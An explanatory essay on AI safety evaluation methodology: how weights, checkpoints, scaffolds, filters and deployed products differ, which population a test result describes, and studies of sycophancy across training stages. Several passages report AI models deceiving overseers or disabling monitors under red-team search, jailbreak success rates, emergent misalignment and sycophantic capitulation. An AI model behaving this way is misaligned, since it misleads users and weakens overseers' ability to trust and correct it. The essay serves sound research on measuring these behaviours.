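# What counts as "the model" in AI safety experiments: weights, checkpoints and deployed products

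## What can "the model" mean in an AI safety experiment?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. AI safety researchers test these models to learn whether they refuse dangerous requests, mislead users or misuse tools. They usually report their results under the model's name, but the name alone doesn't identify what they tested, because companies often use the same name for a file of learned numbers, a service that other programs call over the internet, and a chat app with its own instructions and filters.

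The sentence "we tested model X" can describe several different experiments. Suppose a paper contains that sentence and reports that X refused 90 of 100 requests for help with a crime. The researchers may have downloaded X and run it on their own hardware, with no text added before each request. They may have sent the requests from a script to the company's servers. They may have put X inside software that let it browse the web and run code, and counted refusals there. Or they may have typed the requests into the company's chat app. A parent who wants to know what the app would tell a teenager would learn something different from each experiment.

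Published papers often name a model without saying exactly which version they used. Of the 286 software-engineering papers that *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) covers, 92% name the language model but only 16% give its exact version. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 papers on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences. It finds "model ambiguity" in more than a fifth of them, meaning that a reader could not work out which version, size or compression of a model had produced the result. More than a fifth also drew conclusions about models that the tested ones did not represent. Neither review is specifically about AI safety, though the second includes a group of papers on the safety of generative AI.

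### Weights, checkpoints and chat-tuned models

The thing that an experiment tests and counts as one "model" is its unit. The smallest candidate is the weights, the learned numbers of a network. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the weights fix a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | text so far)

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) calls this function the language model in the strict sense and says it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. By this definition, ChatGPT is an application built around a language model. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) had already urged readers to distinguish the models from "the systems of which they form a part".

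Developers produce weights in stages. Training on a very large body of text gives a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised examples of good answers, preference training (people or other models rank answers) and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some test. The result, without any product around it, is a chat-tuned model. Developers save the weights many times during this process. Each save is a checkpoint, and two checkpoints are different functions even if they share a name. A dated checkpoint that the developer releases is also called a snapshot.

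Some developers also make a helpful-only model, which they train to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful ones. Testers use it to find out what a model can do when it does not refuse.

As Shanahan describes, someone has to add two loops to any of these to get a conversation. The inner loop picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the weights again until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. The inner loop's rule for picking tokens can change how often the reply is a refusal. Suppose that after a harmful request the weights give probability 0.6 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.4 to one that opens a helpful answer. A "greedy" rule, which always picks the most likely token, produces a refusal every time. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities produces a helpful answer in four runs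 out of ten. Most services have a setting called temperature, T, that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the same weights produce a helpful answer in about three runs out of ten.

### The path of one request

Most people use a model through several more layers than this. For example, a pharmacy chain might build a chatbot on a commercial model, and a customer might type, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?"

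The chatbot's software first assembles a longer text. It begins with the system prompt, the instructions that the provider or the application's developer places before the user's message, which might tell the model to recommend a pharmacist in doubtful cases. The software then adds items from memory, such as a note from last month that the customer has kidney disease, and passages it has looked up in a drug database. A chat template, a short piece of code that ships with the model, formats all of this into one sequence and may add other material, such as today's date. The weights may therefore receive several thousand words when the customer wrote only eight.

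A safeguard filter may check the text before it reaches the model. The filter is a separate classifier or rule that blocks or replaces inputs or outputs. If it blocks an input, the customer gets a stock reply and the model never runs.

Whatever passes goes to an API endpoint, an address where programs send requests to a hosted model. The request names a model, but the name may be an alias that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. The service may also route requests among several models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, came in several variants with a "real-time router" to choose among them (von Csefalvay, *The end of isotropy and the rise of metadynamic AI*). The business scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), complained that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model could change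 within a single conversation.

The host's machines then use the chosen weights to compute token probabilities, sometimes with the weights in a compressed form that stores each number with fewer digits. A sampling rule picks tokens using these probabilities, but researchers who call an endpoint cannot always set that rule. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports that two of its endpoints, claude-sonnet-5 and gpt-5, did not accept a temperature setting, so both ran on their provider's default.

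The tokens may be a tool call instead of an answer, such as a search for known interactions between two drugs. Software around the model runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the weights again. A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools or splits its task, and a model inside one works as an agent. A single question can take dozens of calls to the weights.

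An output filter may then cut or replace the finished draft. The app displays the result, and may hide the model's intermediate reasoning and add a warning. Real products arrange these steps in different orders and leave some out. The served system is everything that produces an answer at a given time (weights, instructions, filters, settings, tools and hosting). The deployed product is that system as users experience it.

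Up to four parties influence the path: the provider that trained the model, the host that runs it (often the same company), the developer of the application and the user. Researchers who download the weights take over most of these roles.

| Layer | Who usually controls it in a commercial service | Who controls it when researchers run downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider in its own app; application developer through the API | Researchers, plus the chat template's defaults |
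| Memory and looked-up documents | Application developer; user in part | Researchers, who often use none |
| Input and output filters | Provider, host or application developer | Researchers, who often use none |
| Alias and routing | Provider or host | Nobody: the file stays the same |
| Weights | Provider | Provider, unless the researchers retrain them |
| Compression and hardware | Host | Researchers |
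| Sampling rule | Provider, or the developer where the endpoint allows it | Researchers |
| Tools and scaffold | Application developer; user where accounts need connecting | Researchers |
| Display | Application developer | Researchers, who read the raw output |

Each party typically sees only the part of the system it manages, as Neumann and Singh (2026) stress in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. Open weights do not solve this, because the software around them can stay closed. This makes it hard for an experimenter to tell which part caused a result. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, distinguish guardrails that training builds into a model from guardrails outside it. If the pharmacy's chatbot declines a question, the refusal may come from post-training, the system prompt or a filter, and all three can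 look the same on screen.

### Why no test is of the weights alone

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the dependence into a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the weights. S is the scaffolding, defined broadly to include the prompt, memory, retrieved documents, tools and interface. C is the context, which covers the users, the task and who oversees it. In their example, two clinics use identical weights. One passes each question straight to the model and returns the first response. The other instructs the model to ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies first. When asked about a drug interaction, the first clinic's system answers immediately, while the second's waits until it has the missing facts. A test of M gives the same result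 for both clinics. Anyone who infers B from M therefore assumes that S and C either stay fixed or make no difference.

A test of the "bare model" is therefore still a test of some S. The weights determine the probability of the next token given a text, but they don't determine the text or the rule for picking a token. The experimenter has to choose both, although sometimes the software sets them without the experimenter noticing.

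Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the effect of one such unnoticed choice, the date that the chat template inserts. They ran six chat-tuned models with 3 to 24 billion weights on four benchmarks, always with the greedy rule, and changed only the date. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every output exactly. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median 6.6% of test items switched between correct and incorrect, and moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. Average scores moved by only about two percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. A change of date is therefore more likely to affect a claim about a particular answer, which safety work often depends on, than one about an average score. The researchers also reproduced jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) on one small Llama model, and 15–32%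 of them stopped working under a different date. None of the eleven evaluation programs they audited fixes the date by default. The experiment did not include the largest commercial models, which may be less sensitive to the date.

### The argument for testing systems

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, argued in a November 2024 webinar, *Large Language Models Get the Hype, but Compound Systems Are the Future of AI*, that a language model does nothing by itself. It produces output only when someone supplies a prompt and a sampling method, and those three parts already make a minimal system. Potts concluded that everyone who has measured "a model" has measured a system, and that evaluators and regulators should focus on systems because people only ever use systems. He made the point again in an August 2025 blog post, *Claude 4.1, Genie 3, and GPT-5 are compound AI systems,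 not simply models*.

The same set of weights can be used to answer an arithmetic problem directly, to write out the steps first, or to write out the steps and use a calculator. These three systems will score differently, and it is hard to say which score is the model's own. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Google's Gemini, which was announced with a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. To get that score, Google sampled 32 reasoned answers per question and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. With a plain prompt containing five worked examples, Gemini scored 83.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five examples, so whether Gemini beat that score depended on the procedure used with its weights.

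Developers have good reason to look for the procedure that scores best. A published capability score is then roughly a maximum over the systems that the developer tried:

reported score of M ≈ the highest score among the systems tried on M

Researchers often test for dangerous behaviour by trying prompts and set-ups until a model deceives its overseers or disables a monitor. On the systems view, such a result shows that at least one system built on the model's weights behaves this way. Critics object that the model would never have done so without the prompt, but on this view the objection fails, because no model does anything without a prompt. A search for the worst case is not designed to show how many of the systems in use behave this way.

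*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends treating the model, prompt and scaffold together as the target of evaluation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's guide *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product. It tells evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with the same tools, memory and filters.

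### What speaks for studying weights

The case on the other side starts from the same formula, in which M is the one term shared by all products built on a model. If post-training leaves a model inclined to flatter, or someone plants a hidden trigger in the weights, every product inherits the problem, even where a filter masks it. A provider cannot test the thousands of applications its customers will build, but it can test the weights before release. It can also retrain them, which fixes the problem in every product that adopts the new version. Comparisons between companies also need a common set-up. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede much of this. They accept tests under fixed inputs as a useful and often necessary proxy for capability, and object only to treating the scores as evidence about deployment.

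Their own experiment partly supports both sides. They ran three models under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which instructions applied scored how well each answer helped the user to check it, with a maximum score of 2. Instructions that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. The sample is small, with 15 transcripts per combination of model and instructions, but the result is evidence against treating S as a fixed bonus that works the same on any model, because the effect of the instructions depended on the weights. *Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) cites supporting research in which larger models gave way less to attempts to change their core preferences, which would limit how far the surrounding layers can reshape behaviour.

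The two positions are closer than they look. Weights have properties of their own, including how behaviour changes with the surroundings. Researchers can study that property by holding M fixed and varying S and C. A test with one prompt and one sampling rule shows behaviour under only one set of conditions, and a paper is misleading if it presents that result as the full pattern.

The border between weights and system also moves. Schiestle and Imbrie, in *AI System to Model Innovation*, trace how techniques that begin as additions around a model later become part of its training. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way of writing prompts, and OpenAI then trained it into the weights of its o1 model. In 2022, "the model without step-by-step reasoning" was a natural baseline, but with a model like o1, researchers have to do extra work to create it.

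### The missing middle

Neumann and Singh argue that evaluators largely test foundation models and finished applications, leaving a gap between the two. Audits of foundation models (large general-purpose models that many applications share) measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. Audits of applications examine final outputs in a setting such as a hospital or a bank. Memory, system prompts, looked-up documents, tools and filters lie between the two, and researchers mostly examine them one at a time, if at all. They call this gap the missing middle.

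Their example is a mental-health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and the memory layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A layer of therapeutic guidelines classifies this as a workplace problem and applies the matching protocol. A safety filter then combines the signals and escalates the passing remark as a high-priority case of possible burnout. An audit of the model would show that it can recognise distress, and an audit of the application would show which intervention the user received, but neither would show how the model's recognition of distress led to that intervention.

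Layers can also override each other. OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks its own platform rules above the application developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. A higher layer may therefore cancel a developer's safety instruction without the developer knowing. In the later paper, Neumann and Singh sort the changes layers make into five kinds: adding information or abilities, altering how the model processes a request, bringing in personal context, removing or suppressing content, and changing the presentation. Testing one layer with the others switched off will miss effects that need two layers acting together.

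This argument is based on structure, and the chatbot is hypothetical. Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such chains go wrong. The benchmark audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues gives some evidence that tests do cluster away from the middle. They coded 16 well-known benchmarks on eight features of interaction between people and systems. None of the benchmarks scored whether a system helps its user check an answer, and only one even partly covered whether the user can steer how the system reaches it. The features come largely from research on human-computer interaction, and they accept that a different list would have produced different results.

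A test of the finished chatbot can show whether it escalates harmless remarks, but not which layer is responsible. The test already includes the layers' effects on each other, so a regulator who only wants to know how today's version behaves may not need separate tests of the middle layers. Neumann and Singh grant that testing the finished chatbot bypasses the chain, and they want audits of the layers to complement tests of models. If the chatbot's maker later replaces the memory component, the old result won't show whether the false alarms will stop.

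## Which group of systems does a result speak for?

Anyone who applies the mental-health chatbot's old test result to a version with a new memory component is generalising. Statisticians call the group a result describes the "population". In an election poll, the population is the voters and the sample is the people who answered. In a safety test, the population is a group of systems, but readers can't tell which group from the sentence "model X refuses 90% of harmful requests".

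Suppose testers get this 90% from a pharmacy's chatbot. They could present it as a finding about the weights inside the chatbot, the training that produced those weights, everything developers could build on them, the pharmacy's service that week, or what its customers experience. Each claim needs different evidence, because the testers have to vary whatever differs within the group that claim covers.

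| Unit | Population that a result can describe | What testers have to vary |
|---|---|---|
| One saved checkpoint | That file, under the settings of the test | Requests and repeated runs |
| A training recipe | All models that the recipe could produce | Training runs |
| A set of weights | All systems that developers could build on it | System prompts, filters, tools, sampling rules |
| One served system | Its answers between two dates | Requests and times of testing |
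| A deployed product | The conversations that its users have with it | Users, accounts, tasks, length of conversation |

Sending more requests to one system gives a more precise figure for that system but no information about others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) draws a comparison with a reading experiment. A person who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations of one person, and a model that answers 40 prompts in a session similarly provides 40 observations of one model. Counting those answers as 40 independent participants is an error called pseudoreplication. When a study includes very few models, the paper advises treating comparisons between them as descriptions of those models only.

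A claim about a served system applies to that system on the dates it was tested. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that hidden updates can change a system between two rounds of data collection, so a difference between March and June results may come from the provider rather than from anything the researchers did. For a product, the population also includes its users. Testers who ask one short question from each of ten new accounts sample very little of what long-standing customers see, because those customers have stored memories and long conversations.

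### One artefact or a training procedure

Training starts from random weights and uses the training texts in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes claims about an artefact, the particular set of weights in the experiment, from claims about the procedure that produced it, which could have produced many other sets. The paper studies BERT, an earlier Google language model that thousands of papers had studied, mostly through a few public checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data.

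They added software to each copy to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured bias as the correlation between the software's errors and the real share of women and men in each occupation. Accuracy was about 63% for every copy, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that spread came from training the added software, but a large part came from the pretraining seed. A researcher who tested a single checkpoint could have reported that BERT has almost none of this bias or a great deal of it, and either report would have been correct about that checkpoint.

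Sellam and colleagues also compared two ways of reducing the bias with text in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns. Training from scratch on this text gave an average correlation of 0.19, against 0.26 for a short extra round of training at the end. To check this difference, they redrew their sample at random many times. The advantage of training from scratch vanished or reversed in 0.5% of the draws when they redrew only the training runs, but in 13% when they also redrew the 60 test occupations. A claim about a procedure therefore has to allow for chance in both the training and the test questions.

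Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked the same question about refusals. They used 75 base models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes (choices of training texts and ways to filter them). They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, and then had each of the 150 resulting models answer 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with per-prompt failure rates that correlated at 0.984 after a correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs of the same recipe, not much above the 0.779 for models from different recipes.

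Part of the 0.811 correlation comes from the prompts themselves, since some break almost every model and some break almost none, which pushes any two models towards agreement. The most successful of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most successful on its partner in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. When red-teamers publish the best attack on a checkpoint, their finding therefore applies mostly to that checkpoint.

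Even with its seed recorded, a training recipe still describes a range of possible models. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining twice with the same seed, and the copies agreed with the original, and with each other, only slightly more than models from different seeds did (about 0.84). Graphics processors don't carry out a long computation exactly the same way each time, and the small differences grow during training.

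The data had more effect on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed on. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in failure rates between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, though all three shares have wide uncertainty. Even so, a study that compared two recipes using one model of each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time. These models are all small, with at most one billion weights. Repeating the experiment on larger ones takes a lot of computation, since a single run of a model with seven billion weights can take about 15,000 hours of processor time. It is not known whether commercial models vary as much from run to run.

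Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, takes much less computing to repeat than the initial training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, with five random seeds for each combination. The models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests in every combination, but the size of the increase was less consistent. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. The experiment supports a claim about the procedure, that fine-tuning these two models on these data lowers safety, but the 82% figure describes only the model produced by one run.

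Whether an effect appears at all sometimes seems to depend on the seed. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for this in 12 open models, with two fine-tuning seeds each. Two models showed it with both seeds and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure-code and secure-code versions differed in alignment score by 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.06 points with the other, which was. Some of this disagreement may be measurement noise near the significance threshold. Still, a team that trained Llama with only one seed could have published either a finding or a null result, depending on the seed.

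Other properties vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes, reports that language modelling is largely stable across seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeats fine-tuning with three seeds and finds that some measures of cognitive bias stay steady across them, while others range from near zero to much higher values. Averages over the seeds were more reliable than results from a single seed.

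If a company releases one checkpoint, all its customers receive it, so they don't need to know what another training run would have produced. That information matters to a researcher who recommends a training method, and to the company when it trains the next version.

### Three numbers called "the model's score"

Even with the weights fixed, "the model's score" can mean several things. Let m be a set of weights and S(m) the set of all systems that someone could build on it. (This S is a collection of whole systems, unlike the S for scaffolding in the earlier formula.) Each system s in the set has its own score. One candidate for the model's score is the maximum:

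score(m) = max over s in S(m) of score(s)

Another is an average, in which each system counts in proportion to some weight w(s), with the weights adding up to one:

average(m) = sum over s in S(m) of w(s) × score(s)

The remaining candidate is score(s) for one named system, such as the pharmacy's chatbot on a given date.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Developers build the same three products on two sets of weights, A and B. Each product's score is the percentage of harmful requests it fulfils, so lower is safer. The pharmacy chatbot receives 90% of all requests, the general chat app 9% and the coding agent 1%.

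| | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chatbot | 2% | 17% |
| General chat app | 10% | 18% |
| Coding agent | 42% | 19% |
| Maximum | 42% | 19% |
| Average, each product counted equally | 18% | 18% |
| Average, by share of requests | 3% | 17% |

A is more than twice as dangerous as B when compared by maximum, equally dangerous by plain average, and much safer when averaged over requests. A paper with correct data could report any of these rankings under the heading "harmful compliance by model".

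The maximum suits questions about misuse, because an attacker can choose the system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to connect a model to whichever tools "will maximize its performance" when testing for dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI agree, under its *Safety & Security Chapter* (hosted by the Future of Life Institute), to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. They also agree to match the tools and scaffolds of the model's expected use, so their tests must also take particular systems into account.

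Nobody can test every member of S(m), so a measured maximum is only a lower bound on the true one. Further searching can raise it, so a low maximum after a week is weaker evidence of safety than the same maximum after a year. Someone also has to decide which systems belong in the set. A mathematics exam, for example, may exclude systems with a calculator. The EU chapter lists fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities, but fine-tuning changes the weights. A maximum that includes fine-tuned versions therefore covers models people could make by altering m, as well as systems they could build on m itself.

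An average requires a list of systems and a decision on how much each one counts. Researchers outside a company rarely know how its traffic divides between products, so they often average over their own prompts instead. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) did this with 20 models and 39 tasks, using many rewordings of each task's instructions. On one benchmark, models based on Meta's LLaMA matched those based on Google's T5 when each had its best wording, but fell behind on the average over wordings. Scores from a single wording were so unstable that on one task the model T0pp came first with one wording and ninth with another that meant the same. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers tuning a prompt for one application use the maximum score across wordings, and that those building models for general use measure robustness across wordings.

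The pharmacy needs neither, because it runs one system. That system's score is enough, provided that the test used the same prompt, filters and tools as the pharmacy does.

### Why products on the same weights are not independent cases

Suppose a consumer group tests 12 chat products and finds that most of them flatter their users. If the products run on only four sets of weights, with three products on each, they provide less evidence about the market than 12 unrelated products would, because one unlucky round of post-training could account for three of the failures. Products that share weights are still not duplicates, because their own prompts and filters make them differ.

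Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let n be the number of products, k the number on each set of weights, and r the correlation between the scores of two products that share weights. If every score has variance v and products on different weights are uncorrelated, the average of all n scores has this variance:

(v / n) × (1 + (k − 1) r)

With fully independent products it would be v divided by their number. The effective sample size is the number of independent products that would give the same precision:

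n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here n = 12 and k = 3. If r = 0.8, then n_eff = 12 / 2.6, or about 4.6. If r = 0.2, it is 12 / 1.4, or about 8.6. At r = 1 the 12 products count as four, one for each set of weights, and at r = 0 they count as 12. With four sets of weights and r = 0.8, n_eff can never exceed 4 / 0.8 = 5, even if the group tests a thousand products. Adding a fifth set of weights would raise n_eff more than adding hundreds more products built on the first four.

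The same arithmetic applies to any observations that come in groups. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or give in to users, collected 8,830 responses from 350 prompts, which were repeated across eight model variants and three sets of safety instructions. Responses to the same prompt correlated at 0.171, which reduced the effective sample to about 1,716 and made the published error margins roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects kept their direction in an analysis that accounted for the grouping. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. With 25 prompts written from each template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the nominal number.

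The value of r differs by behaviour, so researchers have to measure it by testing several systems on each of several sets of weights. The variance shares from Chang and colleagues allow a rough calculation for a related case, checkpoints that share a pretraining run. The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in failure rates and the run for 32%, which gives r = 0.81. Among models from a single recipe, the recipe contributes no variance, and r falls to 32 / (32 + 19), or about 0.63. The value therefore depends on the population of models as well as the behaviour. Chang and colleagues found 0.984 for the same kind of pair, but that figure describes which prompts succeed, not how often a model fails. Products on one checkpoint may be more alike than these checkpoints because they also share the final weights, or less alike because their instructions and filters differ.

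Fine-tuned models also provide evidence against using a single value for a whole group of systems. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many models that developers had fine-tuned from two source models. In many categories of misbehaviour, the variation in score shifts between fine-tuned models was larger than the average shift, and the pattern differed by category.

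The formula also treats different sets of weights as independent, which overstates the number of independent cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures are for individual questions, so they cannot be used as r in a study of overall scores. But they suggest that the consumer group's four sets of weights may count as fewer than four independent cases, especially if two come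 from the same company.

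## Do findings about base models carry over to chat-tuned models?

Since post-training starts from a base model, researchers often test a base model to learn about its chat-tuned version, or the reverse. If a chat model flatters its users, they may test its base model to find out whether the flattery came from internet text or from post-training. If a base model shows a worrying tendency, they may warn about every assistant built on it.

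In experiments that directly compare base and chat-tuned models, post-training often preserves the direction of a tendency, such as which side of a political issue a model favors. The strength of the tendency and the set of questions that bring it out carry over less reliably. The longest-running disagreement about this is over sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

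### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) measured sycophancy in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. Each prompt began with a user's short biography and opinion. In one, a researcher named Alice rejected the claim that most recent work on open-ended text generation was on the wrong track. The prompt then asked whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with the claim. A model that ignored the user would match the user's opinion about half the time.

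Perez and colleagues found that larger models sided with the user much more often than smaller ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, made little difference. The pattern appeared even in models without any RLHF, which they described as pretrained models. They called this worrying but perhaps expected, since internet text contains many discussions between people with similar views.

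The blogger nostalgebraist found the result hard to believe. The prompt gives almost no information about the assistant, so a model that predicts text well should be unsure whether the assistant agrees with Alice. To check, nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models:

| OpenAI model | Training | Average probability of the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| curie | Base | 48% |
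| davinci | Base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised fine-tuning | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised, with highly rated answers | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised, with highly rated answers | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 93% |

In a more careful rerun in 2023, davinci scored about 54%, and a commenter with access to the base version of GPT-4 got 57%. OpenAI's base models therefore favoured the user's view slightly or not at all, while two of the tuned models agreed with the user almost every time. Tuning alone does not explain the difference, because OpenAI listed the same training method for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which scored 60% and 95% respectively.

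Nostalgebraist and several commenters, including an author of the Anthropic paper, then tried to explain why the two companies' models differed. They considered whether the choice of statistic was responsible, but switching to the paper's statistic barely changed nostalgebraist's results. Nostalgebraist had originally averaged the probability of the user's view, while the paper had counted how often that view was the more likely option. If a model gives the user's view a probability of 0.55 on every question, the average is 55% but the count is 100%.

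The prompts also differed slightly. Anthropic's began the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding these words moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%.

The remaining suspicion was that the model with "zero steps of RLHF" was not a true base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had prepared models for RLHF with context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to behave as if its prompt contained some sample conversations. Those conversations featured a polite and helpful assistant, so a model could have learned to be agreeable from them. But nostalgebraist had already asked Ethan Perez about this, and Perez replied that the paper used no context distillation.

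Nobody found the cause. The two companies trained on different text, and one commenter suggested that a base model's agreement depends on how often people in its training text agree with each other. Outsiders could not test this idea on Anthropic's models, which were internal to the company.

Google's base models behaved more like Anthropic's. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran three of the Perez tests on the PaLM family in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the model with 8 billion weights to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model. Tuning made a large difference in Google's models and some of OpenAI's, but hardly any in Anthropic's test.

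Anthropic's result also depended on the kind of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) retested a 52-billion-parameter helpful-only model from the Perez study throughout its reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to change its answers to match the user's suggestions and its feedback to match the user's tastes. Its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

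### Two behaviours with one name

By 2026, several developers were publishing checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers could follow one model from base to release. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 checkpoints from five families, mostly with 7 to 8 billion weights. They separated two behaviours that earlier studies had called sycophancy. Deference is a shift towards a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" above a multiple-choice question. Capitulation is when a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects.

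They also measured how far a claim moved the model, as well as whether the answer changed. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an option. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

A claim can switch a model's answer to the suggested one only if its push is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers' log probabilities. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.50 and the suggested one 0.25, a gap of about 0.7. A tuned model gives them 0.96 and 0.01, a gap of about 4.6. A claim with a push of 1 changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, even though it moves both by the same amount. Counting changed answers would therefore make the tuned model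 look less sycophantic.

Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty. Tuned models changed their answers less often than their base models did when the prompt contained the claim, but the claim pushed them at least as much. The base models already shifted more in response to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of such claims, and in 196 of 200 cases the same claim had the stronger effect on both the base model and the released model. Part of the effect is not deference, because a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it produced at least half the push of the professor's statement.

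Capitulation, by contrast, increased with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most of the base models dropped at most 20% of their correct answers, even among low-confidence ones. Released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence correct answers. Preference training, which followed supervised fine-tuning, reduced capitulation in one family (Tülu 3) and increased it in another (OLMo 2). This is evidence against the common view that preference training is the source of sycophancy.

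Yao and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies disagreed largely because some measured deference and others measured capitulation. This explains much of the disagreement in the later literature, but not the original dispute. Perez and nostalgebraist both measured deference, since they put the user's opinion in the prompt and asked a single question, yet their base models gave different results.

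### Where the newer studies disagree

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, used the same objection and also drew questions from the MMLU exam. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 48% of its correct answers and the tuned version 72%. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 58% and 75%. Both studies found that models gave in more often after post-training, but Yao and colleagues report no more than 20% for the same Llama base model at any level of certainty. The weights and the wording of the objection were the same, so the difference must come from the rest of the set-up, such as the prompt format, the choice of questions or the scoring.

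Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much sharper contrast between base and tuned models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion, irrelevant facts and wrongly answered examples. In four of five model families, the base model switched from the correct answer to the cued one only 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base model switched 11 times and the tuned model about 5,950 times.

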